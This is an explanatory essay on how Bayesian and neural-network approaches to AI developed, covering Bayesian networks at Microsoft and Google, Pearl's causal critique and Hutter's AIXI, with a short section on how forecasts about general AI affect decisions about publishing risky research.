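# The prediction that Bayesian methods would lead to general AI, and what its fate says about judging risky research

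## What was predicted and what happened instead

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get better at a task by using data. In one family of methods, explicit probabilistic inference, a researcher writes down hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and has the machine revise those numbers by the rules of probability as data come in. The researcher states what each part of the model means. In another family, the researcher sets up a neural network, a very large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, and has the machine adjust the weights a little at a time in whatever direction reduces its errors.

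From the late 1980s to the mid-2010s, many researchers expected probabilistic methods, usually called Bayesian, to lead to general machine intelligence, meaning machines that can handle almost any intellectual task. Neural networks have come closest so far.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a workshop has a machine that stamps out metal parts. One part in ten is faulty when the machine is in good order, and half are faulty when its die is worn. From experience, the owner thinks the die is worn about one day in five, so before looking at today's parts she assigns prior probabilities of 0.8 to "good order" and 0.2 to "worn". Then the machine makes two parts, and both are faulty.

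Bayes' rule tells her what to believe now:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, D is the data, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses she is considering. Two faults in a row have probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the machine is in good order and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the die is worn. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.008 and 0.05, which add up to 0.058. Dividing each by that total gives the posterior probabilities, 0.14 for good order and 0.86 for worn.

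What she probably wants, though, is a forecast for the third part. For that she averages over both hypotheses in proportion to their posteriors:

P(next part faulty | D) = 0.1 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.86 ≈ 0.44

This is the posterior predictive. If she had used only the more likely hypothesis, she would have said 0.5. The difference is small here, but it distinguishes the Bayesian method, which keeps every hypothesis that still has some probability. In realistic models, a continuous range of parameter settings replaces the two hypotheses and the sum becomes an integral, which usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly.

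The attraction becomes clearer when researchers chain several such steps together. *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence* (Ghahramani, 2015) works through a medical case with four variables, which are a genetic predisposition, a genetic marker for it, a rare disease and a symptom. Before any observation, the probability of the disease is about 0.000011, or 1 in 90,000. Observing the symptom alone raises it to 0.00088, observing the marker alone raises it to 0.00079, and observing both raises it to 0.06. Nobody had to write a rule for the combination, because the result follows from the rules of probability, and a doctor could inspect and dispute every number that went in.

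Ghahramani also relies on two arguments that this was more than a handy technique. The first, based on the physicist Richard Cox's axioms, is that degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability if they are to meet a few modest requirements. The second, the Dutch book argument, is that an agent whose beliefs break those rules will accept bets that are guaranteed to lose it money. Both are good arguments about coherence, but coherent beliefs can still be badly wrong, and neither argument shows how to compute good beliefs with practical computing resources.

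### Training by gradients

*Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes the rival procedure. The program receives an example, such as a photograph, and computes a score for each possible label. An objective function measures how far the scores are from the desired ones. The program then computes the gradient, which is how much the error would rise for a tiny increase in each weight. It moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction and repeats the process with another small batch of examples until the average error stops falling. In a network with many layers, the program computes the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input.

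A model of the workshop could have a single weight, which stands for the machine's fault rate, and be trained on the same two faulty parts. The gradient steps would push the rate towards 1, because that value best fits two faults out of two. The owner's 0.44 seems much more reasonable. The Bayesian answer is clearly better with two data points, but its advantage is less clear with a very large number of them. Ghahramani himself cites the classical result that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a model with a fixed set of parameters concentrates around one point near the best fit as data accumulate.

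A gradient-trained network can still output probabilities, such as 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "wolf", but it ordinarily has no probability distribution over its weights. Training produces one setting of the weights, and the network's predictions are based on that setting alone, even though others would have fitted the data about as well.

### Two reviews in one issue of *Nature*

On 28 May 2015 *Nature* published both of these reviews, sixteen pages apart. The date is convenient for checking respectable opinion, since neural networks were already winning contests but it was still possible to think the future lay with other methods.

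Ghahramani, a professor at Cambridge, forecast that probabilistic modelling would play a "central role" in ever more powerful AI systems and lead to substantial advances within the coming decade. He thought that probabilistic programming could prove revolutionary. In this approach, a researcher writes a model as a program that makes random choices, and an inference engine works out which choices would have produced the observed data. He noted that neural networks did not overtly represent uncertainty about their own structure or parameters, and he set aside their successes as pattern recognition with plenty of data. He was interested in problems where a decision depends on how uncertain one is.

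He also answered the worry that enough data makes Bayesian methods unnecessary. Some Bayesian models grow in complexity with the data, so they can keep learning as more arrives. And many large data sets are collections of small ones. A hospital with millions of records may still have very little information about any given patient. That second point seems right for the problems medical statisticians work on, but much less relevant to a system that learns from most of the text on the internet.

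LeCun and colleagues had a plainer reason for their forecast. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, needs very little engineering by hand, so it can take advantage of any increase in computing power and data. They expected learning without labelled examples to become far more important, and language systems to improve once they learned to attend selectively to parts of a text. Those predictions have held up well, except that they expected the language systems to be recurrent networks, which read a text one element at a time.

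The Cambridge review shows that *Nature*'s editors thought the probabilistic programme deserved equal prominence, and later that year Ghahramani gave an invited lecture on the same theme, *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2015), at the main conference on neural computation. This doesn't show that most researchers agreed with him. He wrote that probabilistic approaches had only recently become mainstream, and that people in the field still argued over how much it mattered to represent uncertainty fully. He also never explicitly claimed that Bayesian methods would produce general intelligence. That stronger claim came from a smaller, more theoretical group, some of whom took as their ideal AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that no computer could run.

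The blog essay *Magna Alta Doctrina* gives an account from the other camp. Its writer had bet on brain-like networks, and he remembers the standard AI textbook of the time treating them as one odd and unpromising tool among many. He divides the field into "connectivists" and "formalists", and says that few or none of the formalists foresaw that the necessary learning algorithms already existed and mostly needed scaling up. He admits that this division is close to a strawman. He also wrote the essay after his side had won, so it is better evidence of the mood than of how many people were on each side.

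### The turn

By the late 1990s, according to LeCun and colleagues, most of the machine-learning community had abandoned neural networks. Researchers commonly believed that gradient descent would get stuck in poor local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve even though much better settings exist elsewhere. This turned out to be rarely a problem in large networks, but for years hardly anyone trained one big enough to find out.

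The change came with the ImageNet competition of 2012, in which programs had to sort photographs from the web into 1,000 categories after training on about a million labelled examples. A deep network nearly halved the error rate of the best competing methods. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) that the network had 60 million parameters (the weights) and that they trained it on graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Computer vision researchers switched to deep networks within a few years.

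Language took longer. The older statistical method counted how often short sequences of words occurred, and it was limited because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. It also treated words as unrelated, so data about "Tuesday" didn't improve its predictions about "Wednesday". A neural language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training places words with similar uses near one another. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that no longer read text one token at a time. For each token, it computes how relevant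 the other tokens in view are and mixes in information from them accordingly, which suits parallel hardware and very large training runs.

That recipe is still in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro rest on deep learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek is one developer that publishes details of its training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a transformer with 1.6 trillion parameters that the company trained on 33 trillion tokens. At each step, the training program computes the gradient for a block of weights, blends it with earlier gradients, rescales the result and subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights. This is a more elaborate version of the method LeCun and colleagues described in 2015. DeepSeek puts the model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, so these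 details don't describe a frontier model. The company trained its newer model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), on 45 trillion tokens, again using gradient methods.

### What "central" could mean

Whether the forecast was wrong depends on what "central" means, and Ghahramani's own usage shows how vague the word is. In passing, he calls a neural network for translating between English and French "a probabilistic model with 384 million parameters". If that counts, every chatbot of 2026 is a probabilistic model too, and his forecast could hardly have been wrong.

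On the boldest reading of the prediction, *central as architecture*, engineers would build the system itself as a probabilistic reasoner, with stated hypotheses and a probability for each. The leading general systems are not built this way. Antorán Cabiscol (2024) explains in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* that Bayesian inference scores each hypothesis by how well it agrees with the data, and a modern network has too many possible settings to score. *Position* (2026), written by advocates of Bayesian neural networks, says that for models with billions of weights "only crude approximations are feasible" and recommends that their colleagues work on middle-sized ones. But Antorán Cabiscol also notes that probabilistic methods remained the best available for narrower tasks such as automated chemical design, where a program has to decide which experiment to try next.

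One can instead read the forecast as *central as standard*. On this view probability theory describes what any good learner approximates, whatever the machinery inside looks like. Antorán Cabiscol holds something like it: in his account Bayesian probability had codified the rules for learning optimally from data well before deep learning took off. *Magna Alta Doctrina* tries to make the link concrete. Take logarithms in Bayes' rule, and the multiplication of prior by likelihood turns into addition:

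log P(h | D) = log P(h) + log P(D | h) − log P(D)

When the training error is the negative log-probability of the data, a gradient step moves the weights in the direction that raises the middle term on the right. The essay therefore treats each step as a rough Bayesian update, with the step size representing how much new evidence should count relative to everything learned before. The analogy is suggestive, but its limits are fairly plain. The step uses only the slope at one point, ignores the last term, and yields one setting of the weights, whereas Bayes' rule yields a whole distribution. A larger problem with the standard reading is that it is hard to disprove, because almost any successful learner approximates the ideal to some degree. A real test would take a task where the correct posterior predictive is known and measure how far a trained network departs from it.

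The remaining claim, *central as component*, is that techniques from probability theory are useful somewhere inside the system. This one is true. In the last stage of DeepSeek-V4's training, for example, a single network learns to match the outputs of several specialist networks, and the error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. But the claim is also rather weak. Linear algebra is central to AI in the same sense, and predicting that in 1990 would not have been impressive.

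### Why the forecast matters for risk

Capability risk is the chance that a research result, once known, leads people to build dangerous AI systems sooner. The danger may come from misuse, as when criminals use a system to find and exploit software flaws, or from a system that operates outside anyone's control. Before publishing, a researcher who worries about this has to ask whether the result would help anyone build such a system, and the answer depends partly on what kind of system people are going to build.

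An invented case shows how strongly a researcher's view of what general AI will consist of can affect a risk estimate. Somebody discovers a much faster inference method for probabilistic programs. If general AI is going to consist of probabilistic programs, publishing the method has a 30% chance of bringing dangerous systems forward appreciably. If it is going to consist of neural networks, the chance is 2%, because the method would matter only if it proved useful in designs other than the one it was made for. A researcher who gives the probabilistic route a probability of 0.6 should put the overall risk at 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 19%. One who gives it 0.05 should put the risk at 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 3.4%. Like the workshop owner's calculation, this is an average over hypotheses. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than five, even though the researchers agree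 on the risk under each hypothesis.

A group that overrates probabilistic methods as a route to general AI will withhold harmless results that might have been useful, including to people working on safety, while one that underrates them may publish something it would rather have kept to itself. This was a practical question for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that came to keep much of its research private.

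In the invented numbers, more than half of the sceptical researcher's remaining 3.4% comes from transfer, where pieces of the losing approach turn up inside the winning one. Even if she is right that nobody will build general AI out of probabilistic programs, most of her uncertainty remains, because she still needs to know which pieces will transfer.

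## Bayesian networks at Microsoft and Google

In the 1990s, large companies began investing in Bayesian networks, a kind of explicit probabilistic inference. Microsoft used them to help customers with printing problems.

### How a Bayesian network works

A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference* (2014) gives the standard definition, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it.

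Suppose an engineer on a help desk draws a network with five yes-or-no variables. A recent software update (U) may have broken the driver (D), the program that controls the printer. The cable may be loose (L). Either fault can make printing fail (F), and a loose cable usually also turns on a warning light (W).

Without the arrows, she would have to give a probability for each of the 32 combinations of these variables. The last one follows from the others, because they must all add up to 1, so that makes 31 numbers. The arrows let her write the joint distribution as a product of small tables:

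P(U, D, L, F, W) = P(U) P(D | U) P(L) P(F | D, L) P(W | L)

This takes 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 10 numbers. She saves the other 21 by leaving out arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption. For instance, she leaves out the arrow from the update to the light because she assumes that updates don't affect the light. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. A network of 30 such variables with at most three parents each needs no more than 240 numbers, while the full table needs about a billion.

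Now she fills in the tables. One customer in five has just installed an update. An update breaks the driver 30% of the time, and 5% of the other customers have a broken driver, so 10% of all customers have one. One cable in ten is loose. Printing fails 80% of the time if only the driver is broken, 90% if only the cable is loose and 98% if both faults are present. It never fails for any other reason.

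A customer calls to say that nothing will print. Three situations could explain the call:

- loose cable and broken driver: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.0098
- loose cable only: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081
- broken driver only: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072

These add up to 0.1628. The two with a loose cable add up to 0.0908, so the posterior probability of a loose cable is 0.0908 / 0.1628, or about 0.56. The light does not affect this result because nobody has looked at it yet.

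Then the customer mentions that he installed an update this morning. The probability of a broken driver before the call is now 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the same calculation gives about 0.30 for a loose cable. The probability of a loose cable fell because the update made a broken driver more likely, even though the update had no effect on the cable itself.

### Pearl's case for probability

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls this pattern "explaining away" in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), the book that set out the programme. He presented probability as a language for reasoning with partial belief, and he meant it to serve intelligent machines in general.

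The systems competing with his mostly used if-then rules. To handle uncertainty, their designers attached a degree of certainty to each rule and combined the degrees with formulas that only resembled probability theory. Van der Gaag, in *Belief Networks in Plausible Reasoning*, calls these quasi-probabilistic models theoretically disappointing and recalls that interest in probability as a foundation for AI declined after them.

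Pearl argued that such systems are convenient because they ignore context. A program can easily apply a rule such as "if printing fails, suspect the cable with certainty 0.56" because it doesn't have to check anything else. But the rule is wrong once the customer mentions the update. The designer could add a rule for failures after updates, but she would then need others for when the light is also off, and so on. A Bayesian network can calculate the right adjustment from the ten numbers it already contains.

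The obvious objection to using probability was that it required too many numbers and too much calculation over the whole model at once. The graph solved the first problem by reducing how many numbers were needed. To solve the second, Pearl proposed that each variable exchange messages with its immediate neighbours. A message summarises what the evidence on one side of an arrow implies for the variable on the other side. If the network has no loops, even when one ignores the direction of the arrows, every variable ends up with its exact posterior once messages have crossed the network.

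The book also covers medical diagnosis, generating explanations, decision-making and the relation between probability and logic. This breadth helps explain why readers took it as a plan for machine reasoning. But only one of Pearl's ten chapters is about learning a network's structure from data, and it deals mainly with trees and closely related networks. The plan mostly depended on somebody already knowing the variables and how they were connected.

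### Microsoft's bet

Steve Ballmer, then a senior vice president at Microsoft, had doubts about an expensive plan for an internet service with film reviews and local listings, because entertainment wasn't the company's strong point. Bill Gates answered that Microsoft's competitive advantage was its expertise in "Bayesian networks", according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Improbable Inspiration* (Helm, 1996). Gates also brought up Bayesian systems in answer to a question about when computers would understand human speech. That remark comes fairly close to the idea that these methods would give computers abilities they had always lacked, though neither remark was a forecast of general AI.

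Microsoft had acquired the expertise in 1993 by hiring Eric Horvitz, David Heckerman and Jack Breese. As students at Stanford they had built networks to help diagnose patients without surgery. Horvitz told Helm that the approach suited medicine because it could combine carefully gathered records with experts' less precise knowledge of how things work.

By 1996 Microsoft offered two free web services that used Bayesian networks, one to diagnose printing problems and one to help parents work out what was wrong with a sick child. Peter Hart, who ran a research centre for the copier company Ricoh, said that his Bayesian system let the company's help desk answer twice as many questions in almost half the time. A consultant to the US Navy had designed a network to identify incoming missiles. Older methods took two or three minutes, but the crew had about 30 seconds. These were the developers' own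 claims, but they describe useful products, and some AI experts hoped for a revival of their field.

Helm's article is also a good record of how neural networks looked from outside the field at the time. It describes them as useful for limited tasks, such as spotting odd credit card transactions, but unable to identify an incoming missile because nobody would ever have enough examples to train a network. That argument was sensible for missiles. The article mentions much more briefly that getting a Bayesian network to update itself from new knowledge was still "cumbersome". In hindsight this was the larger problem, because data and computing power were about to become far more plentiful, while experts' time was not.

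Microsoft's most visible product of this kind was the Office Assistant, the animated helper (a paperclip by default) that came with Office 97. It grew out of the Lumière project. Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* describes the project's Bayesian models, which linked a user's goals and needs to the state of the program, the user's recent actions and any words typed as a question. If someone had been working on a chart and then seemed distracted, the model would raise the probability that they needed help formatting it.

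Many users found the Assistant irritating, and Microsoft eventually dropped it. Blaming Bayesian networks for that would be unfair, because *The Lumiere Project*, the 1998 paper on the work, claims only that the prototypes were the basis for components of the Assistant. Also, even an accurate estimate of what people want isn't enough to decide when to interrupt them.

Bayesian methods probably helped Microsoft more in places where customers never noticed them. In *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising in Microsoft's Bing*, Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues describe a system that predicted whether a user would click on an advertisement. The system kept a bell curve of plausible values for each weight in its formula and updated the curves by approximate message passing as new data came in. TrueSkill, which Herbrich presents alongside the advertising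 work in *Distributed, Real-Time Bayesian Learning in Online Services*, rates players of online games and finds them suitable opponents. Neither system was close to a general reasoner, since each estimated one kind of quantity using a model that people had designed for that purpose.

### What exact answers cost

Pearl's message-passing algorithm gives exact posteriors only in networks without loops, but realistic networks tend to have loops. For example, two diseases form a loop if each can cause the same two symptoms.

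In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in general Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network could therefore also be used to solve a large class of other problems quickly, including many in scheduling and circuit design. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A logic puzzle illustrates the connection. The task is to determine whether some true-or-false unknowns can be assigned values that satisfy every condition on a list. In the corresponding Bayesian network, each unknown is a variable that is true with probability ½. Each condition also has a variable, which is true exactly when the condition holds, and a last variable is true exactly when all the conditions hold. The puzzle has a solution if and only if the last variable has a probability above zero of being true, so a program that could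 always compute that probability quickly could solve any such puzzle quickly.

*Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that finding only the single most probable explanation of the evidence is, in general, just as hard. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby extended the result to approximate inference. *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, a page from the French national research organisation CNRS, concludes that the only solution is to simplify the problem.

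Approximating by sampling can be very slow when the observed findings are rare. In a simple sampling method, the program runs the network forwards many times, choosing each variable's value at random using the probabilities in its table, and keeps the runs that match what the doctor observed. If she observed ten independent findings that each occur in one patient in ten, only one run in ten billion will match. Better sampling methods exist, but no known method avoids this problem in every network.

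These proofs concern the worst case, so on their own they weren't a strong reason to worry in 1990. Finding the best weights for even a very small neural network is NP-hard too, yet gradient descent found good ones. The timing of the computation mattered more in practice. A trained neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each new question, however hard the question is, while a Bayesian network has to solve a new inference problem for each new set of observations, and some of those problems are enormous.

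Drawing the graph is also laborious. An expert can name the parts of a printer, but it is much less clear what the variables should be for a photograph or a paragraph of English. Learning the graph from data is possible in principle, but five variables already allow 29,281 graphs without cycles, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. A fixed list of variables also poorly describes a world where the number of objects keeps changing. Probabilistic programs later relaxed this limit.

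### Google's network of a million topics

Google's engineers tried to get round both obstacles at once. In October 2002 Georges Harik and Noam Shazeer filed a provisional patent application for a "Probabilistic Hierarchical Inferential Learner", or PHIL, according to their later application, *Method and apparatus for characterizing documents based on clusters of related words*. PHIL was a giant Bayesian network, and Shazeer, who helped to build it, was later one of the researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

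Their fullest description of the network is *Method and apparatus for learning a probabilistic generative model for text*, a patent application that Google published in 2007. The model represents a short text as a set of words produced by hidden concepts. One concept might produce "elephant" with probability 0.5 and "grey" with probability 0.4, while another produces "grey" and "skies". This explains why "grey" often appears with "elephant" and with "skies", but "elephant" and "skies" rarely appear together.

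When several active concepts could produce the same word, the model treats them as independent attempts, a rule called noisy-OR. Three concepts with link weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all fail with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.496. The engineer's printer table followed the same rule, since 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98. Noisy-OR needs only one weight per parent. Harik and Shazeer typically allowed about a hundred parents for each node, and an ordinary table for a hundred yes-or-no parents would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

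The system learned its concepts, without being given a list of them, from query sessions. A session was all the words one person typed into the search engine in one day. A user might look up *The Graduate*, then Dustin Hoffman, then autism (because of *Rain Man*), with a search for fast cars in between. Over billions of sessions, real connections recur far more often than accidental ones.

A fully Bayesian treatment would keep a probability distribution over every possible link and infer which concepts were active in every session. The application's example has 5 million concepts, a million words and 5 billion sessions, which comes to some 5 × 10²² links. The time for exact inference also grows exponentially with the size of the network. Harik and Shazeer call the straightforward method "impossibly expensive" and describe several shortcuts.

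The inventors used Pearl's message passing even though the network had many loops. In their application, they explain the danger with the example of a rumour. A tells B that the stock market will rise, B tells C, and C tells A that someone else expects it to rise. A then becomes more confident because she has heard her own opinion repeated. Evidence can circulate in the same way in a network with loops, and the messages may settle on a wrong answer or never settle. The inventors found that the results were usually accurate in practice.

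They also stopped tracking most of the uncertainty about the weights. For each link, the system kept only the probability that the link existed and one best value for its weight. To find that value, it combined the evidence from all the sessions into a single function, took the logarithm and searched for the point where the derivative was zero.

Finally, the system ignored nearly all of the model for any given text. The trained model had about 1.3 million topics, but to analyse the query "palo alto restaurants" the program needed a network of only eight nodes and sixteen links. It found a topic for restaurants in general, one for the area around San Jose and one for Palo Alto restaurants. The last of these included the names of two real restaurants.

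Google used the model in advertising. *Google's Second Most Important Algorithm?* (2018), a blog post that draws on Steven Levy's history of the company, identifies PHIL as the technology behind AdSense, the programme that places relevant advertisements on other people's websites. The blog is not a strong source, but the claim is plausible because the patent application lists this use among several others. A talk announcement on Meetup describes Rephil, which seems from its name to be a successor to PHIL, as "a giant Bayesian network with concepts as nodes", learned from terabytes of text and used throughout Google. Rephil could identify "apple pie" as more similar to "chocolate cake" than to "apple ipod".

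PHIL met the textbook definition of a Bayesian network, and it worked at a scale that few people in 1988 would have thought possible. But it had lost much of what made Pearl's programme distinctive. Its concepts had no declared meaning, so engineers had to guess what each cluster was about from the words in it. Each of its weights was a single best value found by optimisation. In these respects it resembled later neural language models, which also learned from unlabelled text. It was much weaker than they were in one way, because it ignored the order of words. It treated "grey elephant" and "elephant grey" as the same text, and could never have written a sensible paragraph.

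In a 2025 interview (Patel, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*), Shazeer recalls that many people were excited about Bayesian networks at the time, and that he was too. He was later won over by the task of predicting the next word, which is simple to state and has practically unlimited training data. He also gives much of the credit for deep learning's success to hardware that made large amounts of arithmetic practical. His career is only one case, but it suggests that people can learn from working on a losing approach and then build the winning one. Someone who checks only which techniques transfer would miss that.

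### Correlation and causes

Pearl came to think that probability alone was not enough. The printer network shows why. Suppose the warning light comes on with probability 0.95 when the cable is loose and 0.05 when it isn't. The engineer could reverse the arrow from the cable to the light and recalculate the two tables by Bayes' rule. The new network would give each combination of the variables the same probability as the original did, so no amount of data from watching printers could favour one network over the other.

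They give different probabilities of a loose cable if somebody unscrews the bulb. With the original arrow, the probability stays at 0.1, because the light is only an effect of the cable. With the reversed arrow, it drops to about 0.006, which wrongly implies that removing the bulb makes a loose cable less likely. Pearl distinguishes the two cases by writing P(L | do(W = off)) for the first and P(L | W = off) for the second, where "do" means that someone sets the value from outside instead of merely observing it.

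This became his best-known objection to deep learning. He argued that a neural network fitted to observations captures associations, and that associations alone aren't enough to work out what an action would cause or what would have happened if a person had acted differently. Answering such questions also requires causal assumptions or experiments.

The objection applies equally to many Bayesian networks, including Google's PHIL. Every few rounds of training, the program renumbered its concepts so that broad ones came before narrow ones, and it reversed links between concepts to fit the new order. It rescaled the weight of each reversed link so that the two concepts would still occur together about as often as before. Causal arrows can't be reversed this way. By then the arrows in Google's model were just bookkeeping, and the distinction that mattered to Pearl was between causal models and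 all others, which put PHIL in the same group as neural networks.

The argument is weaker than it looks when applied to large language models. It assumes a learner that only observes how variables change, but text is full of causal claims and reports of experiments. For example, a person can learn from a printer manual that a loose cable turns on the light. A model trained to predict the manual's words can learn this in much the same way, without seeing a printer. Some models can also do a form of experiment by writing and running a program, changing a line and checking the effect.

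So a language model can acquire causal knowledge. Correct answers about printers or smoking don't show that it can reason reliably about causes, because those answers may have been in its training data. A good test would be for researchers to describe an invented mechanism using made-up names, ask the model what various actions would cause, and compare its replies with effects they had calculated in advance. Pearl's objection is a good reason to run such tests, but it doesn't prove that the models must fail them.

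Bayesian networks are still used, mostly where data are scarce and someone has to justify the numbers. Forensic scientists use them to weigh several pieces of evidence together, and reliability engineers use them to trace how the failure of one component might lead to others. Epidemiologists draw causal graphs like Pearl's, often without probabilities, to decide which differences between patients to adjust for.

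## AIXI and the attempts to approximate it

Someone has to choose the variables in a Bayesian network, and the system can't consider a cause that nobody included. In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff found a way around this in theory, by treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis. Around 2000 Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, combined Solomonoff's method of prediction with a rule for choosing actions, and called the resulting agent AIXI. No computer can run it, but Hutter argued that it defined general intelligence and left only the computational problem to solve.

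### Every program as a hypothesis

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol in a sequence. Its hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run anything any other computer can run. Each program is a string of bits, and no program is the beginning of another. A program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes the prior probability that the data begin with the string x as

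ξ(x) = Σ{p} 2^(−ℓ(p))

The curly brackets show what the sum runs over, in this case every program p that makes the machine print something beginning with x.

Suppose a machine has only three programs. Program 0 prints zeros forever, program 10 alternates between 0 and 1, and program 110 prints a single 0 followed by ones. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Only the last two are consistent with the data 01, so the posterior predictive probability that the next symbol is 0 is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8) = 2/3. The prior favours short programs, which is one way to make precise the old advice to prefer simple explanations.

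For any sequence that a program can print, Hutter derives a limit on the total error:

Σ{t} (1 − ξ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁))² ≤ ½ ln 2 · K

Here ξ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) is the probability given in advance to the symbol that came at step t, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. If K is 1,000, the right-hand side is about 347. Every time the true symbol gets a probability below one half, the left-hand side grows by more than 0.25, so this can happen at most 1,386 times, even if the sequence goes on forever. Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sequences whose probabilities a program can compute. The theorem assumes almost nothing about where the data come from.

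### How AIXI chooses

An agent also affects what it sees. AIXI's hypotheses are therefore programs that take the agent's actions as input and output its observations and rewards, where a reward is a number that measures how well it is doing. At time t, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = argmax{aₜ} Σ{oₜrₜ} … max{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

In this formula, a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs q that reproduce the agent's whole history and would also produce one particular future, given the actions in that future. The round bracket is the total reward in that future, from now until m steps ahead. The other sums average over what the environment might do, and each "max" means the agent will choose the best action at that later point, given what it has seen by then. "Argmax"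 picks the action that makes the whole expression largest.

Suppose the environment is a box with two buttons and only four programs are possible:

| Program | Weight | Button A | Button B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | pays 1 coin | pays nothing |
| 10 | 1/4 | pays 1 coin | pays 3 coins |
| 110 | 1/8 | pays 1 coin | pays nothing and breaks the box for good |
| 111 | 1/8 | pays nothing | pays 1 coin |

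The agent has pressed A once and received a coin, which rules out program 111. It has two presses left. Pressing A twice earns 2 coins under each remaining program, so the value of this plan is (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) × 2 = 1.75.

If pressing B first pays 3 coins, the agent should press B again, for 6 coins in all. If it pays nothing, the agent should switch to A, which earns 1 coin under program 0 and none under program 110. The value of pressing B first is 1/4 × 6 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 = 2, so AIXI presses B.

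With only one press left, the agent would choose A, because 0.875 is more than 0.75. B is worth trying only when there is time to use what it reveals. The exploration follows from the calculation, so AIXI needs no separate rule for curiosity. This was a large part of its appeal, because the learning agents of the time mostly explored by occasionally acting at random.

### What Hutter claimed

Hutter writes that there are strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. His central statement on this, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", is a claim rather than a theorem. He also defines an ordering of agents by intelligence, in which AIXI ranks first. But the ordering scores agents by expected reward under the same prior that AIXI uses, so the result follows almost immediately from the definition.

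He did prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Bill Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) how little this guarantees, and adds that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI. Hibbard points out that an agent that starts with a good deal of knowledge about the Earth can easily do better than AIXI on Earth, as long as it does worse in some other environment.

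Hutter also described limits that apply to any agent. In one of his examples, the first action leads to either permanent reward or permanent failure, with no clue about which action is good. Any agent must fail in one of the two possible worlds. His other example resembles a combination lock. One combination out of a million takes only about 20 bits to write down, but an agent that learns only whether each guess is right or wrong may make 999,999 wrong guesses before finding it. So the guarantee that prediction errors stay roughly proportional to K has no equivalent for action.

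Hutter wrote that he had reduced the AI problem to "(mere) computational questions", but admitted that this might only have moved the problem to a different level. His claim is usually read as the purest form of the Bayesian prediction, and researchers at MIRI later used AIXI as a simplified model of a very capable agent. Hutter also guessed that neural networks might help make the theory practical by processing the inputs and outputs.

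### Why nobody can run it

Calculating ξ(x) requires knowing which programs eventually print x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, others never do, and no general method can tell them apart. A computer could run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to a total when it prints x. The total would approach ξ(x) from below, but nobody would know how close it was.

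Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. A program with an inflated estimate would always be selected, so AIXItl first generates all possible proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their expected reward. At each decision, it runs every remaining program, cuts off any that exceed the time limit, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

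The time for each decision is of order 2^l × t. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, there are about 10³⁰ programs. Even if each program took a single operation, a computer that performed 10¹⁸ operations a second would need 40,000 years for one decision. Searching through the proofs takes time of order P² × 2^P, where P is the permitted length of a proof in bits, and Hutter expects P to be much larger than l. His theorem is true, but these running times make the algorithm impractical.

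### A version that played Pac-Man

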